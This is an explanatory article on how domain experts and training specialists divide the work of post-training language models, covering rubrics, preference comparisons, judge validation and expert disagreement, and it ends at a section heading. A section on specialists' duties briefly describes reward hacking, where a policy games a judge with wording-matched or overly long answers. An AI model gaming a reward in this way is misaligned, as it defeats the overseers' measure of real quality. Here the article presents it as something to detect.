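# How domain experts and AI training specialists divide the work of training a model

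## What do domain experts and training specialists each contribute?

Language models learn professional work in two stages. They first learn to predict text from a large collection of documents. In the second stage, called post-training, developers train them to answer questions and carry out tasks well. When the tasks are professional, two groups of people shape what the model learns in post-training. A *domain expert* is a person with professional knowledge of the task, such as a physician, a lawyer or a scientist. A *training specialist* is an engineer or researcher who designs the rewards and runs the training. Experts judge whether an answer is correct, what it is for and how much confidence it deserves. Specialists turn those judgments into a signal that a computer can apply many thousands of times, and they monitor what the model learns from it. Training is called *expert-in-the-loop*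 when experts contribute their judgments repeatedly, as examples, criteria, ratings or corrections.

This pairing is older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned with if–then rules. One of the first, MYCIN, performed medical diagnosis using rules that came from physicians. A "knowledge engineer" questioned the experts about their decisions and wrote the results into the program. At first there was little method to this, and researchers just sat down with the experts and started programming. Getting knowledge out of people and into the system was slow, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Modern training eases one part of that bottleneck, because experts no longer have to state every rule they follow. They can say which of two answers is better and leave the rule implicit. But their time is as scarce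 as ever, and much of the method described below is meant to get the most out of a few hours of it.

### One training cycle

A training cycle starts with prompts, the questions or tasks the model will practise on. Experts often write them, since they know what comes up in their work, and specialists select and balance them. The experts then supply either examples of good answers or criteria for recognising one. The next steps are largely automatic. The *policy*, which is the model being trained, writes several answers to each prompt. A *judge*, usually a second language model working from written instructions, scores them. The score becomes the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise it before the cycle moves on to the next prompts. People periodically check whether the answers have really improved.

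Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, describe a cycle with a clear division of work. At the investment company Vanguard, they trained a small model to rewrite a user's question so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 pairs of question and rewrite with a 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the retrieved documents answered the question. In explaining their grades, the experts repeatedly considered whether the rewrite preserved what the user wanted to know, kept the important names and dates, made the question more specific and came out as clean text. The team turned these four points into a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a task, with weights that the experts supplied. Before training, the team compared a judge's scores with expert grades that it had held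 back.

After that, the experts were no longer needed. Training used about 79,000 questions with eight rewrites for each, so some 600,000 automatic scores relied on roughly 100 expert gradings. That ratio explains why the method is appealing and why the team checked the judge carefully first. The experiment provides less evidence about the value of financial expertise, because its training questions came from Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge queries, and the rubric score was only part of the reward. The rest came from an automatic check on whether the search had found the answer.

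Vanguard's team used GRPO (*group relative policy optimisation*) for the update step. GRPO compares the reward for each of the policy's latest answers to a prompt with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely in future and answers below it less likely, with every word in an answer getting the same share of credit or blame. GRPO therefore needs no absolute standard of quality, but it does need some *reward variance*, meaning difference in reward among the policy's own answers to the same prompt. If every answer gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This can happen often. Bansal and colleagues note that with a pass-or-fail reward and a policy that succeeds one time in ten, every answer fails in about 43% of groups of eight.

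The check at the end of a cycle can also shape the next one. In *APTER* (2026), a framework for training models on specialised reasoning, domain experts define criteria, each representing a lasting professional capability. The specialists' training system then adds up the low scores for each criterion and, where a weakness persists, starts a round of supervised training aimed at that capability.

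### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its reward on people's comparisons of answers. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Specialists first train the model on questions with good answers, so that it learns to respond. Annotators then compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The specialists use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any new answer, and they use its scores as the reward. When the subject is medicine, a physician has to do the annotator's job. The specialists decide what the annotators will compare and agree on written instructions, including for corner cases, with whoever supplies the annotators. The RLHF Book says that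 the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the other one. The model can learn from a physician's ranking of two wrong answers, but the ranking doesn't record that both were wrong.

A computer can check some answers by itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checking function in place of the reward model. To check an answer for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code pull out the final number and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it is not. For programming tasks, the function runs the policy's code on known inputs and compares the outputs. Domain experts do their work mostly before training, when they write the problems and either settle the right answers or say what a valid solution must do. The training specialist writes the checker and picks problems of suitable difficulty, since the policy's answers all get the same score on a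 problem it always or never solves. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 brought this kind of training to prominence, mainly for mathematics and code. It is harder to use for treatment plans or legal opinions, which rarely end in a number that a program can compare with a key.

For work of that sort, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant forms of supervision, preferences and rubrics. A rubric splits a judgment that no program could check as a whole into small criteria that an answer either meets or fails. The judge checks them one at a time, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that code can check. In the standard account, experts write the criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Surge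 AI, a company that supplies such data and so has an interest in showing its value. One expert wrote a prompt and a reference answer, which served as the basis for 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviewed the result independently, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. After training on about 900 of these tasks, a small model met 73.4% of the criteria on unseen tasks, up from 57.9%. That result comes from a single training run. The tasks were mostly business writing and scheduling, so "expert" has a looser meaning there than it would in medicine.

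Experts do not always write the rubrics, however. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, another data supplier, had language models write most of theirs from reference answers. They compared the approaches on HealthBench, a benchmark that grades health conversations against physicians' criteria. A policy trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, about the same as the 35.9% for one trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was lower, at 32.0%. An expert's knowledge may therefore reach the policy through a reference answer as well as through a rubric.

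### The usual split

The two groups tend to divide the work in the same way, whatever the source of the reward. Experts judge whether a claim is correct and what the answer is for, which a literal reading of the prompt can miss. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request will reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, and training will then teach the policy to produce them. Experts also judge how confident an answer should sound. For example, a recommended dose should be stated less confidently if it depends on the patient's kidney function and the patient has said nothing about it.

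Specialists build the training process around these judgments. They design the reward, including how to combine several verdicts into one number. They also design the *elicitation protocol*, the procedure for collecting experts' judgments, which sets what the experts see, which questions they answer and in what form. They look for *reward hacking*, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward to score higher instead of doing the task better. Mehta and colleagues watched for answers that matched the wording of the criteria but had no substance, and for answers that exploited a judge's known biases, such as a preference for length. Specialists also monitor whether the policy is still learning. At Vanguard they tracked reward variance throughout the run, because its collapse was the earliest sign that training had stalled.

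Both groups are needed when a model is trained on a *proxy reward*, an automatic score that stands in for the expert's judgment. The reward model in RLHF and a judge with a rubric are both examples. Specialists can plot the proxy at every step, and it will usually rise because training optimises for it. But quality as experts judge it may eventually start to fall while the proxy keeps rising, which practitioners call *over-optimisation*. The proxy's curve can't reveal this, so someone who knows the subject has to read the answers.

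The word "calibration" causes trouble between the two groups because it has two meanings, both of which matter to expert work. Many training papers use the phrase "calibrating the judge". Mehta and colleagues use it for a procedure in which the person who wrote a criterion grades an answer by hand, checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the right verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. A clearer name is *judge validation*, which means checking that a judge's verdicts match those of experts. To a statistician or a weather forecaster, *calibration* means the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred diagnoses, about eighty should be correct. A judge can agree with physicians on every criterion while the policy it trains sounds certain about everything, because no criterion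 mentions confidence. From here on, "calibration" refers only to confidence.

This division of labour is common practice, not a codified standard, and job titles are a poor guide to it. Someone Vanguard calls a subject-matter expert may be called an annotator, a labeller or a rubric author elsewhere. The division is also not always the same. Experts supplied the weights in Vanguard's rubric, although weighting criteria is part of reward design.

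Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, describe a project in which the division of work between experts and developers shifted. For twelve weeks, one of the researchers observed a university team of a user experience project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer as they built a chatbot to advise teachers. The team drafted the first evaluation criteria from online guides to good practice, found the result generic, and ran three workshops in which teaching consultants, the project's domain experts, revised it. Later the team asked the experts to rate whole conversations against the criteria. The experts found this tedious, so the developers took over the rating, reasoning that they now had a fair idea of how the experts would judge. This was one small team, and it used supervised fine-tuning, where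 the model learns from worked examples, without any reinforcement learning. Still, it shows people with engineering titles doing experts' work as well as their own, mainly because expert time had run short.

### A medication question

In a hypothetical case, a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a model what she can use for back pain. A physician has written a rubric for the question with nine content criteria, such as whether the answer names a suitable painkiller, gives the right dose and lists the warning signs of bleeding. The rubric also has one safety criterion, which an answer fails if it contains advice that could seriously harm her.

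Answer A meets all nine content criteria, but it also says that taking an ibuprofen tablet on bad days will do no harm. Ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding, so A fails on safety. Answer B meets only six of the criteria but contains no dangerous error. The physician prefers B and would do so no matter how polished A was.

This is complete as a medical judgment, but the specialist still has to get it into the training run. A preference record would show that B was preferred to A but not why, and a checking function wouldn't work because there is no final answer to compare with a key. The rubric records the reason as one failed criterion among ten. Whether the policy learns to write answers like B depends on how the specialist combines those ten verdicts into a reward.

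## What do domain experts know that others cannot supply?

The physician in the warfarin case used two kinds of knowledge. One was pharmacology, which ruled out the ibuprofen. The other was about the patient, who is in pain now and will probably take whatever the answer names. Pharmacology helps an expert judge an answer's *correctness*, meaning whether its claims are true and nothing vital is missing, while knowledge of the patient helps with its *purpose*, meaning what she needs it for. Experts have an advantage over other people in both, but not to the same degree.

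### Correctness

Domain experts can tell when a correctly calculated answer is unsafe, which someone checking only the arithmetic would miss. One question in the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the excess acid) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer includes this calculation but recommends only about 150, because correcting the whole deficit quickly could harm him. A grader who knew the formula but not the practice would mark this answer wrong and accept one that recommended all 780.

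Omissions are harder for an outsider to catch, since every sentence in the answer may be true. In *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, Auriel contrasts two rubrics for a legal contract. An engineer who has spent an afternoon reading about contracts checks that the document has the expected sections and a reasonable length. A senior lawyer checks whether the indemnification clause actually limits liability, whether the governing law fits the jurisdiction, and whether the other side could exploit an ambiguity in the payment terms. This is a practitioner's opinion, offered without data, but it shows how a contract could pass every item on the engineer's list and still be worthless to the client.

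Experts have also seen how work in their field tends to go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy using model-written rubrics that included "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes, and another using rubrics without them. Both policies scored 37.2% on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model wrote weak pitfall criteria because anticipating mistakes often takes intuition and experience in the field. That is plausible, but they did not test it by asking physicians to write the criteria.

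### Purpose

In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a list of beginner's Spanish vocabulary is accurate but too basic for the user, who already reads economics in Spanish. To avoid such mismatches, the rubric writers at Surge AI read several models' answers and restated what the user wanted and why, then wrote criteria for the restated request. It is less clear that this takes professional knowledge. A Spanish teacher would know what an advanced learner should practise next, but any attentive reader could see that this user is not a beginner.

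*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two more cases that mainly require attentive reading. One user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric passed an answer that asked for the rate, while a model's rubric passed one that assumed 3%. If the user meant a lump sum, it would grow to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 689,000 at 6%, so the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Another user wanted a program to translate every possible database query from one query language to another, which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and say which queries it would cover. The model's rubric required the program to handle "all the cases" and use particular software libraries, so it failed the answer that admitted this limit.

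Professionals who know what usually happens to the person after the conversation contribute more than careful attention. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared evaluation criteria from five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five language models. The lay users had seen a dietitian or tutor, or used similar services. Everyone wrote criteria for three requests after reading only the request, then revised them after reading three models' answers.

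For a question about a breakfast cereal, one dietitian asked that the answer recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the recommended daily values of fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A language model generated a criterion requiring a detailed assessment of the added sugar. Only the dietitian's criterion contains the nutritional knowledge needed to apply it. A judge that knew nothing about diet could check the dietitian's percentages, but to apply the model's criterion it would have to decide what makes an assessment of the sugar good.

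The dietitians also wanted the model to ask follow-up questions, because correct advice can still fail if it ignores what someone has already tried or is willing to eat. They wrote an average of 2.6 criteria calling for such questions before seeing any answers. The language models wrote none, before or after seeing the answers, though they wrote an average of ten criteria on dietary information, twice as many as the dietitians.

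The models' criteria sometimes conflicted with what the experts wanted. A model added a criterion that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted that term left out. For a pupil stuck on an equation, a model's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps, but a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first one because the pupil wouldn't need the others until it was done. A policy trained on the model's criterion would learn to give fuller answers, which would make it a worse tutor.

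However, experts are not the only people who know what an answer needs to do. Lay users asked for affordable food, plain wording and a clear layout. None of the experts wrote a criterion about visual layout until they had seen some answers. A team that consulted only dietitians, and only before training, would have missed things that mattered to the model's users. Szymanski and colleagues worked with small groups and gave minimal instructions to models from 2024. They also did not test whose criteria were better at picking out good answers.

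### Does it matter who writes the rubric?

Zhang and colleagues ran that kind of test on 1,147 pairs of answers from public datasets in which people had already marked the better one. They favoured difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing either answer. The same judge then chose the better answer in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself and with the annotators' rubric.

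Zhang and colleagues compared how accurately seven judges chose when using human-written rubrics and when using their own. Human rubrics beat the judge's own by between 22 and 28 points, and by about 27 in most cases. GPT-5.1, for example, chose correctly 51.5% of the time with no rubric, barely better than guessing, 54.6% with its own rubrics, and 82.9% with human rubrics. The gap was widest for requests that called for a refusal or other caution. On these, judges were right about 90% of the time with human rubrics but only 25% to 39% with model-written ones, because the model-written rubrics rewarded compliance.

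The models had more trouble writing the criteria than applying them. On 100 of the pairs, people chose correctly 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini and 92% of the time with human rubrics. Extra computing didn't fix the problem, since GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 sampled rubrics than with four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per request, compared with 58.0% with its own rubrics.

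These numbers probably overstate the gap on ordinary requests, since Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that would mislead a superficial judge. They are also weak evidence about professional knowledge, because the nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields, all with experience of evaluating language technology. The gap therefore shows what careful human readers notice and models miss, which is mostly the purpose of a request. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compares model-written rubrics with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, and reports that the models captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed, clinically grounded criteria. But that comparison measures how similar the rubrics are, not how much the missing criteria matter in training.

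The best comparison of training results, by Gunjal and colleagues, shows a much smaller difference. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on HealthBench prompts and tested each version on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, as examples to imitate | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark out of ten, without a reference answer | 23.9% |
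| A judge's mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The last row does not show the model beating the experts, because the model wrote its rubrics from reference answers that drew on clinicians' knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues say that HealthBench's prompts come with expert-written answers, and that licensed clinicians vetted 4,203 of them. The references in their larger medical set of about 20,000 questions, which includes the bicarbonate problem, come instead from public collections of reasoning problems, and they call these references only "proxies" for expert supervision.

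Even without references, the model-written rubrics came within three points of the human ones. When GPT-4o wrote them, the policy reached 34.2%, 0.6 points below its score with human rubrics. Differences this small may be noise, since two runs that appear to share the same set-up scored 35.9% and 37.2%. The form in which expert knowledge reached the policy mattered more. Experts' answers produced the lowest score in the table when the policy imitated them, and contributed to the highest when a model turned such answers into criteria.

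The gap of 27 points in judging probably shrinks to three or less in training partly because the prompts differ. Zhang and colleagues deliberately collected prompts that a literal reading gets wrong, while a training run averages over thousands of prompts, most of which a literal reading handles well enough. A policy can therefore improve a good deal even if the judge gets the unusual cases wrong. If this explanation is right, experts' time would be better spent on rubrics for questions where the obvious reading is mistaken than on rubrics for routine ones. The average score can also mislead, since a policy could gain three points overall while getting worse on the few questions where a mistake is dangerous.

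The training experiment by Mehta and colleagues is good evidence that expert rubrics can teach a skill that transfers, but weak evidence that the rubrics had to come from experts. Their small model's 15.5-point improvement carried over to tests that other teams had built. The model gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, which tests how well models follow complex instructions, and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, which uses conversations of several turns. However, nobody trained a matching model on the same prompts with model-written rubrics. Mehta and colleagues cite another team that gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF with synthetic rubrics, but they acknowledge that the models and methods differed.

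### When experts disagree

Domain experts don't always agree with one another, as HealthBench shows. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, and its developers also asked physicians to check whether particular answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins.

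That level of agreement is strikingly low, given that the physicians only had to say whether an answer met a criterion somebody else had already written, not decide what a good answer should contain. HealthBench calls this disagreement "inherent in the exercise" and attributes it to differing views of what makes a good response. There are only about two judgments for each of the 29,511 cases, so there is usually no majority when two physicians differ.

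Physicians can disagree for several reasons, which call for different remedies. If one physician misread the answer, a second look will resolve the disagreement. If the criterion is ambiguous, someone has to rewrite it. If one physician knows something relevant that the other doesn't, the better-informed view should prevail. But two competent physicians may also weigh the same risks differently without either making a mistake.

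Teams commonly have a reviewer resolve differences between experts. At Surge AI, a senior reviewer settles disputes, which produces a clear rubric but builds one person's opinion into the reward. In Zhang and colleagues' project, two annotators wrote each rubric separately and a reviewer kept only the criteria on which there was consensus. This removes idiosyncratic demands, but it can also remove a point that only one annotator knew enough to make. In medicine, that knowledge may be why the team hired a specialist.

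Averaging the assessments can lose the same information. Suppose four general practitioners and a haematologist, a specialist in blood disorders, assess two more answers to the patient on warfarin. Answer C recommends paracetamol every day for several weeks. The general practitioners pass it, but the haematologist fails it because prolonged regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect and the patient should have an extra blood test. Answer D gives the same advice and adds the test. The haematologist passes it, but two of the general practitioners fail it for alarming the patient unnecessarily. C averages 0.8 and D averages 0.6, so a method such as GRPO will reinforce C over D, and the policy will learn to leave out the blood test.

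The average also doesn't reflect how serious an objection is. An answer that half the panel considers dangerous scores 0.5, the same as an answer that half the panel finds too wordy. The policy gets the same signal for both, although a physician would never treat them as equally good.

### The expertise problem

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, put the haematologist's situation into mathematical form. Standard methods for learning from human comparisons assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. If the better answer is truly better by an amount *d*, the probability that a person picks it is

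1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where β stands for the person's reliability. With β at 0 the person is guessing and picks the better answer half the time. With β at 3 and a quality difference of 1, the person picks it about 95% of the time.

The usual methods apply a single β to everyone. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β depend on both the person, whom they call the teacher, and the comparison that person is judging. A haematologist might have a β of 3 for questions about warfarin and close to 0 for questions about skin rashes. The expertise problem is that the training algorithm can't observe these values, so it has to estimate how reliable each person is on each subject from their choices alone.

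To measure the effect of ignoring differences in teachers' expertise, researchers trained programs on two simple control tasks with feedback from four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different part of the task. In one task, the program had to make a simulated figure walk. Its average final score over five runs was 259 when it picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and 890 when it always asked the teacher who was most reliable for that comparison. In the other task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the average rose from 396 to 756, but results varied so much between runs that the improvement is less certain.

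The experiment shows how much can be gained by asking the right person, but not how to find that person. The program had direct access to each teacher's reliability, which nobody has for real physicians, and the tasks were far simpler than giving medical advice. For professional work, AI training specialists can approximate this by sending each question to someone who practises in that field. This works less well when a question crosses several fields. In the simulation, some comparisons fell outside every teacher's area of competence. A question about a pregnant patient with kidney disease and depression could pose a similar problem, because there may be no single physician who can reliably judge the whole answer.

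A more basic limit of the model of expertise is that it assumes one true measure of quality exists and that people differ only in how reliably they perceive it. That fits the haematologist, who knows a fact about paracetamol that the others have overlooked, but not two haematologists who both know the facts and disagree about whether the extra test is worth the worry and inconvenience. If HealthBench's explanation of why its physicians disagreed is right, much of their disagreement may be of this second kind, and giving more weight to the most competent physician would not resolve it.

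In such cases the experts can write the disagreement into the rubric, for example by requiring the answer to present both options and explain what the choice depends on. Or they can advise the specialists to leave the point out of the reward, so that training doesn't push the policy towards either side. To choose between these, the team needs to know who disagreed and why, so it has to keep each expert's verdict and reasons alongside any combined score.

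## How is expert judgment collected and turned into an automatic grader?

Experts can contribute their judgment in four main ways: writing an answer themselves, choosing between two answers, scoring an answer against a rubric or criticising an answer in writing. A team can keep an expert's reasons only if it asks for them. The method determines how long the experts spend and what kind of reward the training specialists can build. It also affects the budget, since *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours.

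### Four ways to ask

Worked examples usually take the most effort. The physician in the warfarin case would have to write the whole reply to the patient, to the standard she wants from the model. Her reply would show what a good answer looks like, but not which parts made it good or how far another answer could safely depart from it. The reply is also not a reward in itself, but the policy can imitate it, or the specialist can give it to a judge or a rubric writer as a reference, which worked much better in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues.

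In a pairwise comparison, an expert only chooses the better of two answers. The specialist uses many such choices to fit a reward model that gives every answer a score. The usual formula is Daniels-Koch and Freedman's starting formula with β set to 1 for everyone and *d* as the gap between the scores of answers A and B. If experts prefer A two times out of three, A's score should be about 0.7 higher than B's. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to both scores would change nothing, so the scores can't show that both answers are wrong. Experts can also make narrower comparisons. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), computer scientists compared research reports on one quality at a time, in some cases only for questions they had written themselves, so that they knew what a full answer required.

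In rubric scoring, the expert gives a verdict on each criterion, and the simplest reward is the share of criteria the answer meets. This score leaves out anything the rubric's author didn't think of. The verdicts may also be less independent than they look. Researchers in education have found a "halo effect", in which a marker's overall impression of a piece of work affects the marks for individual criteria.

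In a written critique, the expert explains what is wrong with an answer and how to improve it. This preserves most of the reasoning, but somebody still has to turn the critique into a better answer, a criterion or an instruction for the judge. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a language model revised answers using either experts' critiques or just their votes. Both methods improved significantly on the best answers that models had written unaided. Critiques led to better organised and more polished answers, while votes were more effective at removing irrelevant or excessive material. Experts never had to write an answer, which makes them easier to recruit.

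### Comparisons against rubrics in legal work

*JudgmentBench* tests pairwise comparison against rubric scoring, using the same pool of experts and the same tasks for both. The experts were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven took part through their firms' pro bono programmes, and the data supplier Snorkel AI recruited and paid the other 40. The 30 tasks included rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for a first interview with a defendant. Harvey, a legal AI company, supplied the tasks, along with rubrics that legal experts had written and other legal experts had reviewed.

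The team needed to know which documents were better without relying on rubric scores or pairwise comparisons to decide, so it instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). Analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance all varied together with the level. For each task, a lawyer either scored one document from each level against the rubric or compared the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

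| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairwise win rate of the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Tasks in which "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task before ranking the three levels. It is 1 for the intended order and −1 for the reverse. The win rate is the share of individual comparisons that favoured the better document, which was only about two in three, while guessing would give one in two. Pooling makes the ranking much more reliable, because about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people are each independently right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

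Pooling doesn't fix a rubric that measures the wrong thing. When the team compared documents from different levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Scores were spread across the whole range, so the rubrics weren't simply too easy. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities, but most of those matched completeness. Such a rubric can measure whether a memo covers the right points without measuring the quality of its reasoning about them. Rubrics written to capture all six qualities might have done much better, so the result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubric scoring in general.

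Length was a problem in the comparisons because the document of higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. To test the effect of length, the team brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 judgments on pairs they had seen before, but with the weaker document regenerated to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The team estimated the effect of length with a simple model. If *L* is the advantage from being longer and *Q* the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points, then

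- before the change, the win rate is 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3
- after the change, the win rate is 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives an *L* of 13.3 and a *Q* of 7.0, so about two-thirds of the excellent documents' advantage over chance is associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer legal memo can contain more analysis, and rewriting the weaker documents may have changed more than their length. The share not associated with length is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. With lengths balanced, the excellent documents would win 57% of the time under the model. This is close to the 54% for rubrics, although that figure comes from a different set of pairs and the team didn't test rubric scoring for length effects.

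The intended order is also debatable. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience preferred the higher level in 74% of comparisons, but those with twenty years or more preferred it in only 56%. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or disagreed with the prompt's definition of excellence, but there were only seven of them, which is too few to tell.

All eight models that the team tested as automatic judges also recovered the intended order more often by comparing documents than by applying the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered it in 89% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did, which could mean that it judges better or that length sways it more. GPT-5.4's rubric scores put the better document ahead only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It gave better documents slightly more points for meeting criteria but also deducted more from them for faults.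 Without the deductions, the share of tasks in which it scored "excellent" above "intermediate" rose from 37% to 83%. The deductions may have been larger because a longer document gives a judge more to find fault with.

Nobody trained a model on either set of judgments, so the experiment can't show which makes the better reward. A reward model trained on these comparisons might well lead the policy to write longer documents. The study gives good reason to use comparisons for ranking a few finished documents quickly, but less reason to use them as the only training signal.

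### Why teams still write rubrics

People can audit rubrics and judges can reuse them, two advantages that the ranking test doesn't measure. Each comparison covers two particular answers, but the policy writes new ones throughout training, so a reward model has to predict how experts would rank them. A judge can apply the physician's warfarin rubric directly to each new answer to the same question. If the policy later starts recommending ibuprofen, the team can check whether the judge misapplied the safety criterion or the criterion's wording allowed the answer. With a reward model, the team would see only that the answer had scored well.

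Comparisons can also become slower than rubric scoring as the number of answers grows. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgments, or about 54 minutes at the lawyers' median pace, while scoring all eight against a rubric takes 38 minutes. Specialists can avoid this by sampling some of the pairs, but this makes the ranking less certain.

The two methods can be combined. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected expert choices on 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts judging each pair, and used them to train a model that writes rubrics. On new pairs, the model's rubrics picked the experts' preferred report 65.7% of the time. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical ceiling. The ceiling may be higher, because a model can match the majority of three experts more often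 than two individual experts match each other. The team can read the resulting criteria, but the criteria may inherit any biases in the experts' preferences, including any preference for length.

Reusing criteria also has limits. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice with automatic judges, advises teams to document what each criterion is meant to measure and to consider whether its original context affects its use elsewhere. A physician's criterion for answers to patients, such as avoiding technical terms, could penalise a good answer to a nurse.

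### Checking the judge

A rubric is only useful as a reward if the judge applies it as its author would. Mehta and colleagues check this before training. The rubric's author drafts a criterion, grades a reference answer by hand and compares that grade with the judge's verdict. If the two differ, the author looks for an ambiguity in the criterion and rewrites it. Finally, the author makes an edit that should flip the judge's verdict.

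One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge objected to "his heart". Both words start with the same letter, but the criterion's author had meant alliteration as a poetic device, so the author reworded the criterion to specify the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. "His" is normally unstressed, so the phrase no longer counts. With the new wording, the judge agreed with the author on both the original answer and the edited one.

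The last step is needed because a judge that passed everything would agree with the author about every good answer. This step can also expose a badly written criterion. Suppose the physician first writes that an answer must "mention the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin". She and the judge both pass an answer that tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen because of the interaction. She then edits the answer to say that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, so the patient should take it only on bad days. The answer is now dangerous, but the judge still passes it because it mentions the interaction. The criterion should have required the answer to advise against ibuprofen.

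At Surge AI, the rubric's author carries out the whole procedure, but some steps need a domain expert more than others. In medicine, a physician has to decide what the criterion means, grade the answer and make the edit, because an engineer may not know which small change would make good advice harmful. The AI training specialist can run the judge, keep its instructions the same between tests and look for patterns in its errors. When the judge's grade differs from the physician's, the physician and the specialist need to work out why together. The physician may have misread the answer, the criterion's wording may be ambiguous, or the judge may lack the knowledge needed to apply the criterion.

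If the judge lacks the knowledge, Mehta and colleagues recommend putting the correct answer into the criterion, so that the judge only has to check for it, not recall it. They also split criteria that are too broad into parts that the judge can check reliably. Examples can help when the wording of a criterion isn't enough. *Evalet* (2025), a tool for inspecting automatic grading, lets users mark parts of answers as positive, negative or irrelevant examples for a criterion, which are included in the judge's later evaluations. In one scenario, a user marks wordplay as irrelevant to a creativity criterion, and the judge stops counting it on the next run.

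It also helps to show experts how the judge rates real answers. Szymanski and colleagues describe teaching consultants who found disagreements by reading a chatbot's answers beside the judge's ratings. One person involved in the project complained that without a justification for its ratings, the judge was "kind of a black box".

The validation procedure is sensible, but nobody has measured how much it improves training. Mehta and colleagues did not train a second policy on unvalidated criteria for comparison. The procedure also tests each criterion on only one answer and one edited version, so a judge that guessed would get both right one time in four. The policy's answers during training may be quite different from the reference answer the author used to test the judge.

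### Criteria that change as people grade

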